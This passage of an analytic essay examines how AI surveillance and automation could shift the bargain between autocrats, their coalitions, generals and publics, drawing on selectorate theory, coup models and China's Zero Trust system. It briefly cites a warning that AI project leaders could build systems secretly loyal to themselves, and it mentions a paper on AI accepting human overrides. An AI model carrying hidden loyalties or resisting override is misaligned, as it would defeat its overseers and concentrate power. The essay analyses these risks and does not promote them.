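In the middle row, the leader is almost free of his coalition. In the bottom row, he cannot afford to keep all ten loyal. Even if he spent his entire revenue of 100, he could pay off at most five people with that power.

Most writing about AI and dictators assumes one of these rows without saying so. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that dictators would no longer need a coalition if AI that obeyed them performed the key functions of government. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a conference paper on the decline of democracy, suggests that AI could give autocrats a military advantage that makes coups less likely. Both assume the middle row. Forethought comes closer to the bottom row when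 it warns that the leaders of AI projects could build systems secretly loyal to themselves.

These arguments draw on the general idea that rulers depend on people, without using W and S. Explicit uses of the theory in connection with AI have been looser. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which is about whether an AI system would accept a human override, mentions selectorate theory only as an analogy for a calculation that serves a few at the expense of many. bhrdwj (2025), in *Political Economy Semmelweiss*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tells readers to have a chatbot apply the theory to forecasts of AI and robotics over the next 10 to 20 years. The chatbot's answer would depend on what it assumed about the size of the selectorate and the rival's needs, which the prompt doesn't specify.

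The theory breaks down at zero supporters, where the formula still gives a bill of 20 but there is nobody to pay. A leader with no coalition has no insiders for a rival to bribe, so only a foreign army, an uprising or a failure of the machines could bring him down. The 2003 theory doesn't cover machine failure, because its supporters only choose sides and do no work that a machine could take over and do badly.

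### Supporters who do not trust the leader

The formula also assumes that the leader's preferences are known and permanent, so his current supporters are sure to keep their places in the coalition. Zeilberger (2024), in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, points out that this assumption does not fit many autocracies. Stalin, Mao and Idi Amin purged their circles repeatedly, and Kim Jong-un has executed relatives and senior party figures. By contrast, China's Hu Jintao left the party leadership largely intact for a decade.

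Zeilberger compares two extremes. If supporters are sure of their places under the leader but not under a rival, the original result holds. If they are as unsure of the leader as of the rival, the promise of a future place no longer favors the leader, so he has to match the rival's full offer and keeps nothing for himself.

Real cases lie somewhere between, and the formula covers them too. Suppose the leader has ten supporters out of 1,000, and each expects a certain chance of keeping his place in any future year. If that chance is 100%, the total bill is 20. It rises to 22 at 90% and to 34 at 50%. The last figure is slightly more than the leader paid when he needed 500 secure supporters, so shrinking the coalition no longer saves him money.

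This complicates the case where AI makes supporters easier to replace. A large pool of possible substitutes keeps supporters loyal because they fear that a new leader would replace them. Once the current leader starts replacing them himself, they have less to lose by defecting. He would do best to have many substitutes available and never use them.

Some supporters might even welcome the insecurity. Zeilberger observes that a leader who frightens his supporters has to pay more to those who remain, so supporters who expect to survive may tolerate purges or stir up trouble in their own ranks. In the example above, each of the ten receives 3.4 at even odds, compared with 2.0 when secure. But the theory probably exaggerates how much terror costs the leader. Zeilberger's model predicts that purge-prone rulers also spend more on public goods, which is hard to reconcile with Stalin or Amin. One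 of Zeilberger's explanations is that such rulers had weakened every potential challenger, so frightened supporters had nobody to defect to.

### How well the theory fits real autocracies

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors tested the theory in 2003 on outcomes ranging from school spending to economic growth, and coalition size appeared to explain them better than democracy did. Clarke and Stone's *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008) traced much of that success to a statistical mistake. Countries with large coalitions also tend to be democracies, so a fair test has to account for both. The 2003 tests included only the part of each country's democracy score that coalition size could not predict. This gave coalition size the credit for everything the two had in common, just as leaving democracy out would have.

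When Clarke and Stone restored the actual scores, 33 of 70 results lost statistical significance or changed sign. Larger coalitions were associated with lower government spending as a share of the economy, the opposite of the prediction. The original estimate that people in countries with the largest coalitions live 13.5 years longer than people in those with the smallest was more than four times too high.

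Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepted the criticism of their method but stood by their conclusion. They ran new tests without the faulty technique, controlling for other elements of democracy, and found that coalition size had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public and private goods. Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, remained skeptical because the measures were crude, with only five possible values for W and three for S. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, later built a better measure from V-Dem, a large database of expert judgments about political systems. It generally outperformed eight standard indicators of regime type in explaining what governments provide, even among non-democracies alone.

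This evidence helps little in judging the three ways AI might change the numbers. W and W/S had a correlation of 0.99 in the original data, so no test could separate the effect of needing fewer supporters from the effect of having more replacements to choose from. The statistical dispute is also mainly about what governments provide, and much less about whether leaders become safer when they shed supporters.

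*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) argues that leaders last longest with a small coalition and a large selectorate. At first sight, *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen 2026), which summarizes research on the groups that kept regimes in power between 1789 and 2020, suggests the opposite. An otherwise average regime with only one supporting social group had about a 10% chance of breaking down in the following year, compared with less than 4% for a regime with ten or more groups. Regimes with larger coalitions also survived longer, and both patterns held among autocracies alone.

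However, a regime's survival is different from its leader's, and a dictator who narrows his base may well die in office and leave a regime that soon collapses. The supporting groups in this research are also much broader than a winning coalition, since they can include people with no direct part in making policy. Kiflemariam and Knutsen warn that narrow coalitions are vulnerable to coups, but in the estimates they report, larger coalitions are associated with fewer popular uprisings and have no clear effect on coups.

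Gallagher and Hanson's deeper objection is that the composition of a ruling coalition matters at least as much as its size. In the theory, every member of the selectorate wants the same things, so removing ten generals has the same effect as removing ten bankers. China and Vietnam have both achieved rapid growth and large reductions in poverty, although the theory implies that their narrow elites should make them resemble North Korea. In a 2015 article, *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, they add that it is often unclear who belongs to S or W where no effective formal rules govern the transfer of power, and they call the theory a blunt instrument for understanding authoritarian rule.

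The objection about composition seems right, and a better measure of W does not answer it. If AI let two rulers each cut their supporters from 500 to ten, and one kept his security chiefs while the other kept his industrial planners, the theory would predict the same policies from both. It would also miss a ruler who combined growth with repression, because it treats schools, roads, free speech and the right to assemble as a single bundle that a ruler provides more or less of. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith added the threat of revolution to the theory in 2008 but kept the single bundle. As Gallagher and Hanson complain, the revised theory still has no place for a ruler who builds schools to keep the public content and jails anyone who organizes a protest.

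## How does the threat from the masses shape the bargain, and what changes if AI weakens it?

A ruler who jails protesters needs people to arrest and guard them. Giving those people weapons, budgets and a chain of command protects him from the public, but it also gives them the means to overthrow him. Much of what he concedes to generals and security chiefs is in exchange for their protection against everyone else.

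AI could do some of the work of repressing the public. With facial recognition cameras, software that censors posts and systems that identify likely organizers, a ruler might need fewer guards. The guards would also have less to fear from a revolution, and it is unclear whether that would make them more or less dangerous to him.

### When a stronger threat makes a ruler share more, or less

Paine (2020), in *The Dictator's Power‐Sharing Dilemma*, argues that whether strong threats from outside the government lead a ruler to share power depends on whom he would have to let in and what those people fear. The usual view is that such threats force him to share it.

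A rival faction excluded from government may rebel, while one inside it can stage a coup, which is quicker. The faction that took power in Angola at independence knew that excluding its rivals would almost certainly mean more fighting. It excluded them anyway because a coup seemed the more immediate danger, and the civil war lasted for decades. Nigeria's first government after independence also distrusted its rivals, but they belonged to an ethnic minority that already dominated the officer corps. Excluding them would probably have set off a coup or a rebellion, so the government kept them in.

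A dictator cannot meaningfully share power with an organized public without becoming a democrat, so he enlarges the army instead. He then has to bring more elite factions into it, and each gains the ability to stage a coup. A stronger mass threat therefore raises the risk of a coup, unless the elites themselves fear mass rule. Malaysian business owners feared communism, and white South Africans under apartheid feared rule by the African majority. Elites like these won't risk weakening the government by fighting over it, so the leader can safely share power with them. Paine concludes that a stronger mass threat can even make such a leader more secure.

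Weakening the threat would therefore have opposite effects in different countries. If AI had let Malaysia's rulers end the communist threat easily, business owners would have lost a reason to unite behind them. In a country like Angola, AI that was good at finding rebels would have made it safer to keep rivals out.

### Why a general might stay loyal

The guardianship dilemma, the risk that a ruler's protectors will turn their weapons on him, is the military form of the same problem. Machiavelli warned that an able mercenary captain will pursue his own greatness and an incompetent one will ruin his employer. Coups therefore seem most likely when a serious threat forces a ruler to build up his army.

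McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that this overlooks the threat a general inherits after a successful coup. In their model, a ruler appoints and equips a general, the general decides whether to stage a coup, and then a foreign army or a domestic uprising threatens the regime. Whoever controls the army has to defeat the threat or lose everything, so a plotter has to win both the coup and the fight that follows.

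Suppose ruling the country is worth 1 to the general and his present position is worth *b*. Attempting a coup lowers his payoff by *c* and succeeds with probability *s*, and the army defeats the outside threat with probability *q*. Loyalty is worth *bq*, while a coup is worth *sq* − *c*. He stays loyal if *q* is no greater than *c*/(*s* − *b*), meaning the army is unlikely enough to defeat the threat.

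Suppose *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.15. In the model, the odds in any fight depend on the two sides' relative strength, so an army four times as strong as the ruler's guards wins a coup four times out of five. The table gives the strength of the outside threat on the same scale, where the ruler's guards are 1.

| Strength of the threat | Army's chance of defeating it | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup | General's choice |
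|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.65 | Coup |
| 1 | 80% | 0.40 | 0.49 | Coup |
| 4 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | Loyalty, just |
| 12 | 25% | 0.13 | 0.05 | Loyalty |

McMahon and Slantchev find that no coup happens when the ruler and the general both know the size of the threat, although the ruler may have to leave the army weaker than he would like. If the threat has shrunk to 1, for instance, he keeps the general loyal by cutting the army's strength from 4 to about 2.5, which still gives it a 71% chance of winning.

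Coups happen in the model because generals know more about the threat than rulers do. Suppose the ruler knows only that the threat is either 1 or 4. With an army of 4, he faces a coup if the threat is small. With an army of 2.5, he is safe from the general but has only a 38% chance of surviving a large threat.

They also dispute that a nervous ruler should appoint mediocre officers. They argue that because talent costs the ruler nothing and equipment does, he should hire the ablest general and give him fewer troops. This is persuasive only if talent and troops are interchangeable. A gifted general may need very few soldiers to seize a palace, even though he would need many to stop an invasion.

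### Armies that stand aside

*Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine 2022) distinguishes two ways an army can be disloyal to a dictator. It can stage a coup, or it can decline to fight when a crowd or a rebel force tries to overthrow him. Capable armies often survive a change of regime intact, so their officers may have little reason to save him. Paine argues that rulers fear capable armies more for the risk that they won't defend the regime than for the risk of a coup.

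Suppose the officers' position is worth 10 to them under the current ruler. A new government would leave them with 7 if they stood aside, but only 3.5 if they fought and lost. With an 80% chance of crushing the uprising, fighting is worth 8.7 on average, so they defend the ruler. With a 40% chance, it is worth 6.1, so they stand aside. If revolutionaries would leave them with at most 1, the officers fight even with a 40% chance. Paine concludes that only radical movements, which threaten everyone in the regime, make a capable army loyal.

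The alternative is a personalist army, whose officers have no future without the ruler. It will not stand aside, but it is worse at fighting. Paine finds that rulers choose the capable army only when outsiders are strong and the officers would fare badly under outsider rule.

### Two opposed effects

If AI weakens the public, the ruler needs less protection from it. He can run a smaller army, or one chosen for its loyalty to him, and he has less reason to give generals a share in decisions. Threatening to withhold protection also gives his guards less leverage, because they face fewer crowds that they could refuse to shoot.

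The guards also have less reason to be loyal. In the table above, a general who stays loyal when the threat is 4 attempts a coup when it falls to 1, even though his army, his pay and the ruler's guards are unchanged. He used to need the ruler's government to protect him from something worse. He is also more confident of keeping whatever he seizes, because the AI that subdued the public will presumably work for him too.

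The ruler can offset this by cutting the army in time, but he has to rely on the people the cuts will hurt to carry them out. The danger is greatest when surveillance improves quickly and the army is still as large as the old threat required.

*Supporting Information for "Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma"* proves that, with any given type of army, a coup becomes more likely as outsiders get weaker, but that a ruler facing weak outsiders switches to a personalist army, which is less likely to attempt one. Where officers expect to fare badly after a revolution, the risk of a coup therefore rises as the outside threat declines, drops when the ruler switches armies, and then rises again. If the army betrays the ruler, it may prefer to stand aside when outsiders are strong and to stage a coup when they are weak. AI that reliably dispersed crowds would protect the ruler from a popular uprising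 like the one that toppled Ceaușescu, but could leave him more exposed to removal by insiders, like Khrushchev's.

Guards who feel safe may also neglect their work. *Strength in Numbers* (Dragu and Gieczewski 2024) models a security agency that secretly keeps part of its budget and spends the rest on protection only because it would lose some of what it stole if the regime fell. Suppose the budget is 80 and each unit spent on protection adds one percentage point to the regime's chance of survival. An agency that would lose everything it stole spends 40 on protection. One that would lose 80%, perhaps because it had moved the rest abroad, spends 27.5, and one that would lose only half spends nothing. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, grew throughout the 1980s, yet its local branches ignored an order for mass arrests in October 1989.

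The model can be extended to AI. If a surveillance system run outside the agency gave the regime a 30% chance of survival on its own, the agency that spent 27.5 would cut its spending to 12.5. The regime's chance would rise from 27.5% to 42.5%, half the improvement the ruler paid for. AI that made the agency's own officers more effective would instead lead them to spend more, because each unit they spent would protect more of their wealth.

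A ruler also has to care about how his security chiefs get rich. *Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski 2018) distinguishes chiefs who use political influence to take a share of the ruler's income from those who take bribes or run rackets that cost him nothing. In the paper's model, both the ruler and the chiefs do better when political influence is the only option, and the ruler is more likely to stay in power, because chances for corruption distort the chiefs' incentive to stop threats. If AI made security chiefs politically weaker but left them in charge of large technology contracts, it could push them towards corruption, which is worse for the ruler.

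A public revolt also gives a ruler's allies an opportunity to defect. In *Autocrats, Winning Coalitions, and Mass Revolts*, Apolte (2016) describes members of a dictator's coalition caught in a loyalty trap, in which none of them dares to be disloyal. A revolt may let them escape it. AI that prevented mass protests would favor the ruler by removing that opportunity, because a coup is harder to coordinate entirely in private than when a large crowd is already protesting.

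If AI weakens the threat from the masses, military intervention could become either more or less likely, depending on how far the threat falls. In *Contracting on Violence*, Svolik (2013) argues that only an army can defeat a mass, organized and potentially violent opposition, and that it uses this position to demand more from the ruler. He predicts that soldiers are most likely to intervene in politics when the mass threat is intermediate, and his cross-country data support this. If that pattern holds, using AI to reduce a severe threat to a moderate one would make intervention more likely and could leave the ruler worse off than before. Intervention would become less likely if AI went on to remove most of the remaining threat.

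### When automation makes revolt more likely

AI may not weaken the threat from the public. It could put many people out of work and give them more reason to rebel, even as it makes rebellion harder. Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, model this as a conflict between workers, who live on wages, and capitalists, who own the machines. Each task goes to labor or capital, whichever is cheaper. A state acting for all the capitalists can limit automation, tax incomes to pay for public goods, or repress workers.

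The revolt is what economists call a global game. It succeeds if a large enough fraction of workers joins, but nobody knows exactly how many are needed. Each worker has a slightly inaccurate impression of the regime's strength, knows that the others do too, and joins if the regime looks weak enough. This uncertainty gives the game a single outcome. Without it, workers might all revolt or all stay home, depending on what they expected of one another. The regime's chance of survival equals the sum of a worker's wage and any direct cost of revolting, divided by the reward for joining a successful revolt. That reward is proportional to capital income per worker. When automation moves income from wages to capital, workers lose less by revolting and gain more if they succeed, so the regime is less likely to survive.

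The capitalists' expected income is their capital income multiplied by the chance of keeping it. If we leave out the direct cost of revolt, this equals total wages divided by a constant. Oddly, a capitalist state whose only tool was limiting automation would therefore choose the level of automation that maximizes wages.

It has other tools, and the one it prefers changes as automation advances. In the illustration below, a successful rebel gains four times capital income per worker, and workers value one unit of public spending as much as three units of wages. Repression costs 30% of output and leaves a 5% chance of a successful revolt. The last three columns show what the capitalists can expect to keep.

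| Wages | Capital income | If the state does nothing | If it taxes and spends | If it represses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 15 | 23 | 10 |
| 50 | 60 | 13 | 24 | 26 |
| 40 | 90 | 10 | 27 | 48 |

Buying workers off costs more as machines take over more of the work. In the example, the best tax rate rises from 38% to 44%, but the chance of a successful revolt still rises from 6% to 46%. Repression's share of output stays the same, so it becomes the better choice, and a state that represses can then automate further without worrying about revolt. Acemoglu and colleagues call this a complementarity between automation and repression. As capital accumulates, the economy in their model ends up repressive unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive. In a version that begins as a democracy, the capitalists eventually support a coup against it.

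The Mexican state repressed miners who feared losing their jobs to machines, while US authorities facing similar protests, including the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943, found new ways to compensate the miners.

This model assumes a united ruling class. It includes no dictator who can cheat the other capitalists and no general who can overthrow them, so it cannot show whether automation favors a leader or his elite. It does suggest how much both will fear the public, and Paine's argument about Malaysia and South Africa implies that a frightened elite would tend to stay behind its leader.

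Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that the state buys repression at a fixed price, though they note that it requires forces willing to suppress protests. In the last row of the table, repression would remain the better choice until it cost about 47% of output. Guards who understood this could demand far more than 30%. Automating the economy without automating the police would therefore raise the most a ruling class would pay its guards, and the gain might go to the generals. If AI also did the policing, the price of repression could fall, and the state would turn to it at an earlier stage of automation.

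### What AI has done to unrest so far

The best-known measurements come from *AI-tocracy* (2023), in which the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched records of local unrest in China since the early 2010s with government purchases of facial-recognition systems. After unrest, local authorities bought more of these systems, and later unrest declined. Since places that buy more cameras may differ in other ways, the researchers also tested how places responded to weather that usually brings people onto the streets. Such weather led to less unrest where the police had already bought more of the technology. The firms that won the contracts went on to develop more new products, for commercial customers as well as for the state.

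This is good evidence that an earlier generation of AI reduced ordinary local protest. The evidence covers the years before November 2022, when demonstrators in many Chinese cities held blank sheets of paper to protest the government's Covid restrictions.

Anastasopoulos and Lian regard those demonstrations as a failure of automated control. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), they argue that any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold. A low threshold flags and angers innocent people, while a high one misses real opponents. Dissidents are so rare that even an accurate system mostly flags the wrong people. If ten people in a million are real threats and the system is 99% accurate, it will probably catch all ten but also flag about 10,000 others. Citizens then change their behavior to avoid being flagged, and local officials adjust the figures to please their superiors.

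China's pandemic health codes, which classed people as green, yellow or red, are their main example. The codes confined people without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from traveling to a protest. Resentment built up until the government abruptly dropped most restrictions in December 2022. It also detained or pressured some protesters.

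Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they call the perfect police state mathematically out of reach. Their arithmetic assumes a single test. A second, independent check that was also 99% accurate would reduce the 10,000 false alarms to about 100, and AI that can read a case file in seconds makes second checks easy to run. The two checks would probably share some errors, so the real improvement would be smaller. A regime can also stop a protest without predicting who will join it, by finding the few people who organize it or by closing the square. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well when the state already has a suspect. Their point that people adapt to surveillance is stronger, because better software does not prevent people from leaving their phones at home.

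Of Anastasopoulos and Lian's cases, Iran matters most for the bargain between the ruler and his allies. The government installed AI-driven street cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many women kept breaking it. In January 2026, millions of people protested in all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, in a crackdown that may have killed more than 30,000 people. Even with the cameras, the ruler still needed armed men to stay in power.

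Surveillance can also mislead a ruler about how many armed men he needs. People who know they are being watched pretend to be content, so he learns little from their quiet about whether they would rebel if they saw a chance. In McMahon and Slantchev's terms, he would then equip his army for a small threat and might face a large one. AI would solve his problem with his generals only if it gave him an estimate of public anger as good as theirs, and the anger of a frightened public is hard to measure.

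## What happens to the bargain when AI watches the allies?

Software that monitors the public can also monitor the ruler's allies. At present, a ruler learns what his allies are doing largely from other allies, who have their own interests. Egorov and Sonin point out that a ruler who depends on secret services for information in effect shares power and income with them.

Gunitsky describes two uses of AI. Substitution gives a subordinate's job to a machine, while monitoring keeps him in the job but lets the ruler see more of what he does. For example, an AI system could detect a change in a local official's spending or meetings without an informant.

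AI monitoring mainly threatens allies' power to remove the autocrat, because a plot needs secrecy. A general under constant surveillance still commands his troops and can openly refuse an order, so he keeps much of his power to withhold cooperation. Civil servants would lose more of that power, because delaying and leaking work only if nobody can tell who is responsible.

### Why rulers appoint mediocre people

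Better monitoring might ease the loyalty-competence trade-off, which leads autocrats to pass over able candidates as too dangerous.

Egorov and Sonin first modeled the trade-off in 2011. In a simple version of their model, a ruler relies on an aide to tell him whether a rival is weak or strong. The rival can succeed only if he is strong and the aide changes sides. An incompetent aide mistakes weak rivals for strong ones, so the ruler wastes money on defenses. But an able aide is dangerous because he can tell when a betrayal will work, and he risks punishment only if the ruler survives.

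Suppose three in four rivals are weak and a failed traitor loses 10. The table shows the smallest bribe that would persuade an aide who believes the rival is strong to betray the ruler. The last column goes beyond the original model by assuming that surveillance has a 50% chance of exposing a traitor in time to save the ruler.

| Share of weak rivals the aide recognizes | Chance he is right when he thinks a rival is strong | Bribe needed if unwatched | Bribe needed if watched |
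|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 30 | 70 |
| Half | 40% | 15 | 40 |
| 90% | 77% | 3 | 16 |

Surveillance raises the price a rival must pay to buy the ablest aide from 3 to 16, slightly more than the price of an unwatched aide who recognizes only half of the weak rivals. The ruler can therefore appoint the abler aide at no greater risk than before, and the share of challenges that are false alarms falls from 37.5% to 7.5%. If AI works this way, it could make autocracies better governed as well as more secure.

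AI could also make aides more loyal by weakening the ruler's rivals, because an aide won't join a rival's attempt to take power if it is likely to fail. If nine rivals in ten were weak, the ablest aide's price would rise from 3 to 9 even without surveillance. McMahon and Slantchev seem to find the opposite, since their general becomes more dangerous as outside threats fade, but that general wants to rule himself rather than help someone else take power.

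Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, models a subordinate who chooses how loyal to be, knowing that a later ruler might hire him. In the model, less competent subordinates are more loyal, and dictators who care about economic performance hire more competent people and lose power sooner. Surveillance does not make a competent minister less attractive to the next ruler. To keep him loyal, the current ruler would have to detect half-hearted service, which is harder than detecting a meeting with a rival.

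A deputy may try to take power himself. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* previews a model of this risk, developed with Luo and Spencer Pantoja. In the model, a ruler too incompetent to be confident of winning a power struggle does without a deputy, as Uganda's Idi Amin did. Most others choose someone moderately able, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. An exceptionally able ruler can risk an able deputy, as Kemal Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü, who succeeded him as president of Turkey. Surveillance that improved a ruler's odds in a power struggle would presumably let him choose someone abler. However, rulers in the model also do without a deputy when holding power is very lucrative, because any deputy would want to take it. If AI let a ruler extract more wealth from the country, he might choose to have no deputy.

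Evidence from China suggests that the trade-off between loyalty and competence is real. Egorov and Sonin cite research that found the Cultural Revolution replaced the most competent members of the elite with mediocre people. An analysis of 12,000 Chinese military appointments found that leaders favor political loyalists over officers with combat experience when they worry more about domestic threats than foreign ones. Other researchers argue that the Communist Party later escaped the trade-off without AI, through its system of job rotation and promotion, but this is disputed because nepotism seems to play a major role in promotions at the very top.

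A ruler with better surveillance might still prefer mediocre people. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but raises what he stands to lose if he falls. He therefore cares more about loyalty and less about competence, and his decisions get worse. AI that makes purges easy could start this cycle, leaving the ruler with mediocre loyalists whom he also watches constantly. The table's more hopeful result requires him to use surveillance to deter betrayal and to leave alone the able people it clears.

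### Watching in one direction or in both

Surveillance helps a leader most directly by breaking up plots. Conspirators have to sound one another out, and each approach is risky if they even suspect that the leader is reading their messages and tracking their phones. In the one-year example earlier, halving the odds of a successful revolt cut the allies' share from 28 to 4. Purges also become easier. If most senior officials have taken bribes, a system that documents every bribe lets the leader choose whom to prosecute and when, so he can remove officials one at a time before they can unite against him.

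Yet surveillance might spare some innocent allies. Anastasopoulos and Lian object that screening a whole population mostly flags the wrong people, but this objection is much weaker for a small elite. Suppose four of a regime's 200 most senior figures are plotting. A 99% accurate system would probably catch all four and wrongly accuse about two others. At 95% accuracy it would wrongly accuse about ten, which could frighten the rest into a real plot. Accuracy near 99% seems optimistic, because regimes have few past coups to train a system on and generals are careful about what they put in writing.

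In Svolik's theory, the allies can also make mistakes. They see only ambiguous signs of a power grab and may rebel against a leader who has done nothing. Suppose a leader attempts a grab in 20 years out of 100. Suspicious signs, such as an unexplained transfer of officers, appear in 18 of those years and in 24 of the other 80. Allies who rebelled at every sign would rebel 42 times, 24 of them by mistake. If they could examine the orders behind each transfer, and this cut the misleading signs from 24 to four, they would rebel 22 times. The leader would probably also attempt fewer grabs, knowing the allies would notice.

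Surveillance that only the leader controls does not help with the allies' side of this problem. It can reduce purges he carries out from mistaken fear, but it makes deliberate purges of rivals easier, and the allies cannot tell one kind from the other. When Saddam Hussein read out the names of supposed plotters in 1979, his audience could not check the accusation. An AI system's verdict could be just as hard to check, particularly if the system cannot explain it, and the allies would then be unsure what each arrest meant.

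The effect on stability therefore depends on whether the allies can also see what the leader does. If a monitoring agency reported to the whole ruling council and covered the leader's appointments and spending as well as everyone else's, it could make both coups and purges rarer. Egorov and Sonin cite research suggesting that some autocrats benefit from transparency because it strengthens a power-sharing agreement or lowers the risk of an internal challenge. A system that reported to the leader's private office would push the regime towards personalist rule.

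Even a system open to everyone could make a coup impossible to organize. The allies would then be able to see the leader break his promises but unable to stop him.

### Zero Trust and the officials who turned it off

The best-documented attempt to use AI on a regime's own officials is a Chinese anti-corruption system that its researchers called Zero Trust. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's internal control bodies developed it. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Chen's *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off*, published in the South China Morning Post in early 2019.

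Zero Trust could search more than 150 protected databases held by central and local governments. It mapped officials' relatives and friends and looked for events such as a sudden rise in savings, a new car or a bid for a government contract in any of their names. It estimated the chance that each event involved corruption and alerted the authorities if that chance passed a set level. According to a researcher on the project, it was especially useful for suspicious property transfers, construction projects, land purchases and demolitions. It was usually right but could not explain its conclusions well, so investigators had to check them.

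The system had caught 8,721 officials since 2012 for offenses such as embezzlement, abuse of power and nepotism. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. Zhang Yi, a party discipline official in Ningxiang who was still using the system, said its main purpose was to save officials at an early stage of corruption. Lian's distinction between seeing dissent and suppressing it seems to apply to misconduct too.

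Gunitsky thinks Zero Trust probably worked too well for local governments to tolerate. Chen's figures make this less certain. The trial covered 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country's administrative area. Over roughly the same period, the Party disciplined more than 1.4 million members and government employees nationwide, and Zero Trust's cases were about 0.6% of that total. The two counts may not measure the same thing, but they don't suggest that the system caught far more people than ordinary investigators did. Officials may have disliked it because they could not bargain with it as they could with a colleague.

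A discipline official in Xiushui county said nobody was willing to hand over the data, though "a bit of pressure" usually worked. Some officials questioned whether a computer had any right to search sensitive databases, since no law authorized it. Zhang said his agency was under enormous pressure. By the time of Chen's report, Mayang county, Li county and the city of Huaihua had already switched the system off, and the researchers saw little hope of a nationwide version.

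*Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* helps explain what the officials were defending. Nagawa argues that AI threatens their autonomy because it can merge and analyze records once kept in separate systems, letting a leader find and punish disloyal officials in large numbers. Separate records had protected the officials in Mayang, much as they protect civil servants in a democracy. Nagawa wants democracies to adapt the laws that protect officials' autonomy to an age of data. Some Chinese officials raised a similar legal objection to Zero Trust, but the system was still running in Xiushui when Chen reported on it, and the central government could remove the objection by passing a law.

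The case therefore shows that local officials can obstruct a monitoring system when they control the data and nobody powerful insists on using it. The developers had chosen poor, remote places to avoid provoking large-scale resistance, especially from the most powerful bureaucrats, but some of those places still stopped using the system. The case is also thinly sourced, since most of the people who spoke to Chen worked on the project, several of them spoke anonymously, and the local governments did not comment.

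The Zero Trust case is much weaker evidence about the people who could remove a ruler. The system monitored county officials, who do not command troops, and it looked for theft, which leaves a trail in bank and land records, rather than conspiracy, which may leave none. Senior allies would have more power to block such a system, but a leader would also have a stronger reason to force it on them. Xi Jinping brought down Zhou Yongkang, the former head of China's security apparatus, without nationwide AI monitoring, so a determined leader can already remove top officials with ordinary investigators. It is unknown whether AI would let a weaker leader do the same.

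The rollback also did not end AI monitoring of Chinese officials. *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (Kam 2025) describes a campaign that uses tools such as DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model. *China to Deploy AI to Detect Corruption in Bidding on Public Projects*, a Reuters story by Chen and Woo, quotes a local investigator who says his agency has too many tenders to check them all and uses the software for leads. Local leaders also seem content with surveillance that they control. *Across China, AI 'city brains' are changing how the government runs* (Chen) reports that the magistrate of Linshu county can view any of 10,838 cameras from a wall-sized screen. Although systems like this also include anti-corruption features, the magistrate is the one watching the camera feeds.

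### What the watched put into the system

Officials who cannot switch off a monitoring system can still feed it bad data. Rulers have long had the same problem with reports from people. Hosni Mubarak seemed unaware of how unpopular he was the day before he lost power in Egypt in 2011. Egorov and Sonin think Vladimir Putin ordered the 2022 invasion of Ukraine based on poor intelligence about Ukraine's strength and the readiness of his own forces.

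Putkaradze (2024), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, models how such errors build up. A ruler sets a target and corrects any shortfall his advisers report, but they understate it, and their lies grow when the country is in difficulty. Suppose the harvest target is 100, the true figure is 90 and an adviser reports 95. The next year's harvest is 88. If the adviser now tells the truth, the ruler will see a drop of 7, when the real drop was 2, and blame him for it. He reports 94 instead, so his lie grows from 5 to 6.

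In Putkaradze's model, the ruler keeps good control for a few months to a year. The country then slowly deteriorates while he still believes his government is doing reasonably well. Putkaradze matches the model to Soviet grain production between 1928 and 1940. One series of figures is weak evidence for the mechanism, especially because the state was forcing peasants onto collective farms in those years, but the reason for not confessing to an old lie is convincing.

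AI could break this cycle by measuring the harvest without relying on the adviser. The Zero Trust researchers expected some officials to fabricate data, so they had the system compare several sources for discrepancies. It could use satellite images to check whether a funded village road had been built. Roads, crops and bank transfers are relatively easy to check because the official under suspicion does not control all the records.

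Other records come from the people being watched. If a ruler asked an AI system how many of his tanks worked, its answer would depend on maintenance logs. The tank units fill in those logs, and they might falsify them to hide that they had sold the spare parts. Comparing the logs with fuel purchases might expose a careless fraud. Officers who knew about the comparison could falsify both records, but they would need more accomplices, which would raise the risk of exposure.

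There is little direct evidence of officials deceiving AI systems, and the clearest Chinese example involves a system that monitored the public. Officials in Henan reportedly manipulated health codes meant to track infection. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this as a failure to control citizens, but it also misinformed the central government, because its infection data included healthy people whom local officials wanted to keep at home.

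Loyalty is the hardest thing to check, because an ally who knows he is being watched will change the messages and meetings that would reveal it. A general who is plotting carefully may leave the same record as one who isn't plotting. The people who train the system can also bias what it flags. Party discipline officials trained Zero Trust by spending many hours tagging unusual entries by hand, and a discipline chief with friends to protect could have them leave certain patterns untagged. The ruler would then learn less about his security chiefs' allies than about other people's, even before the engineers who run the system decide which of its warnings to pass on.

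## Can AI do the allies' work, and would it obey?

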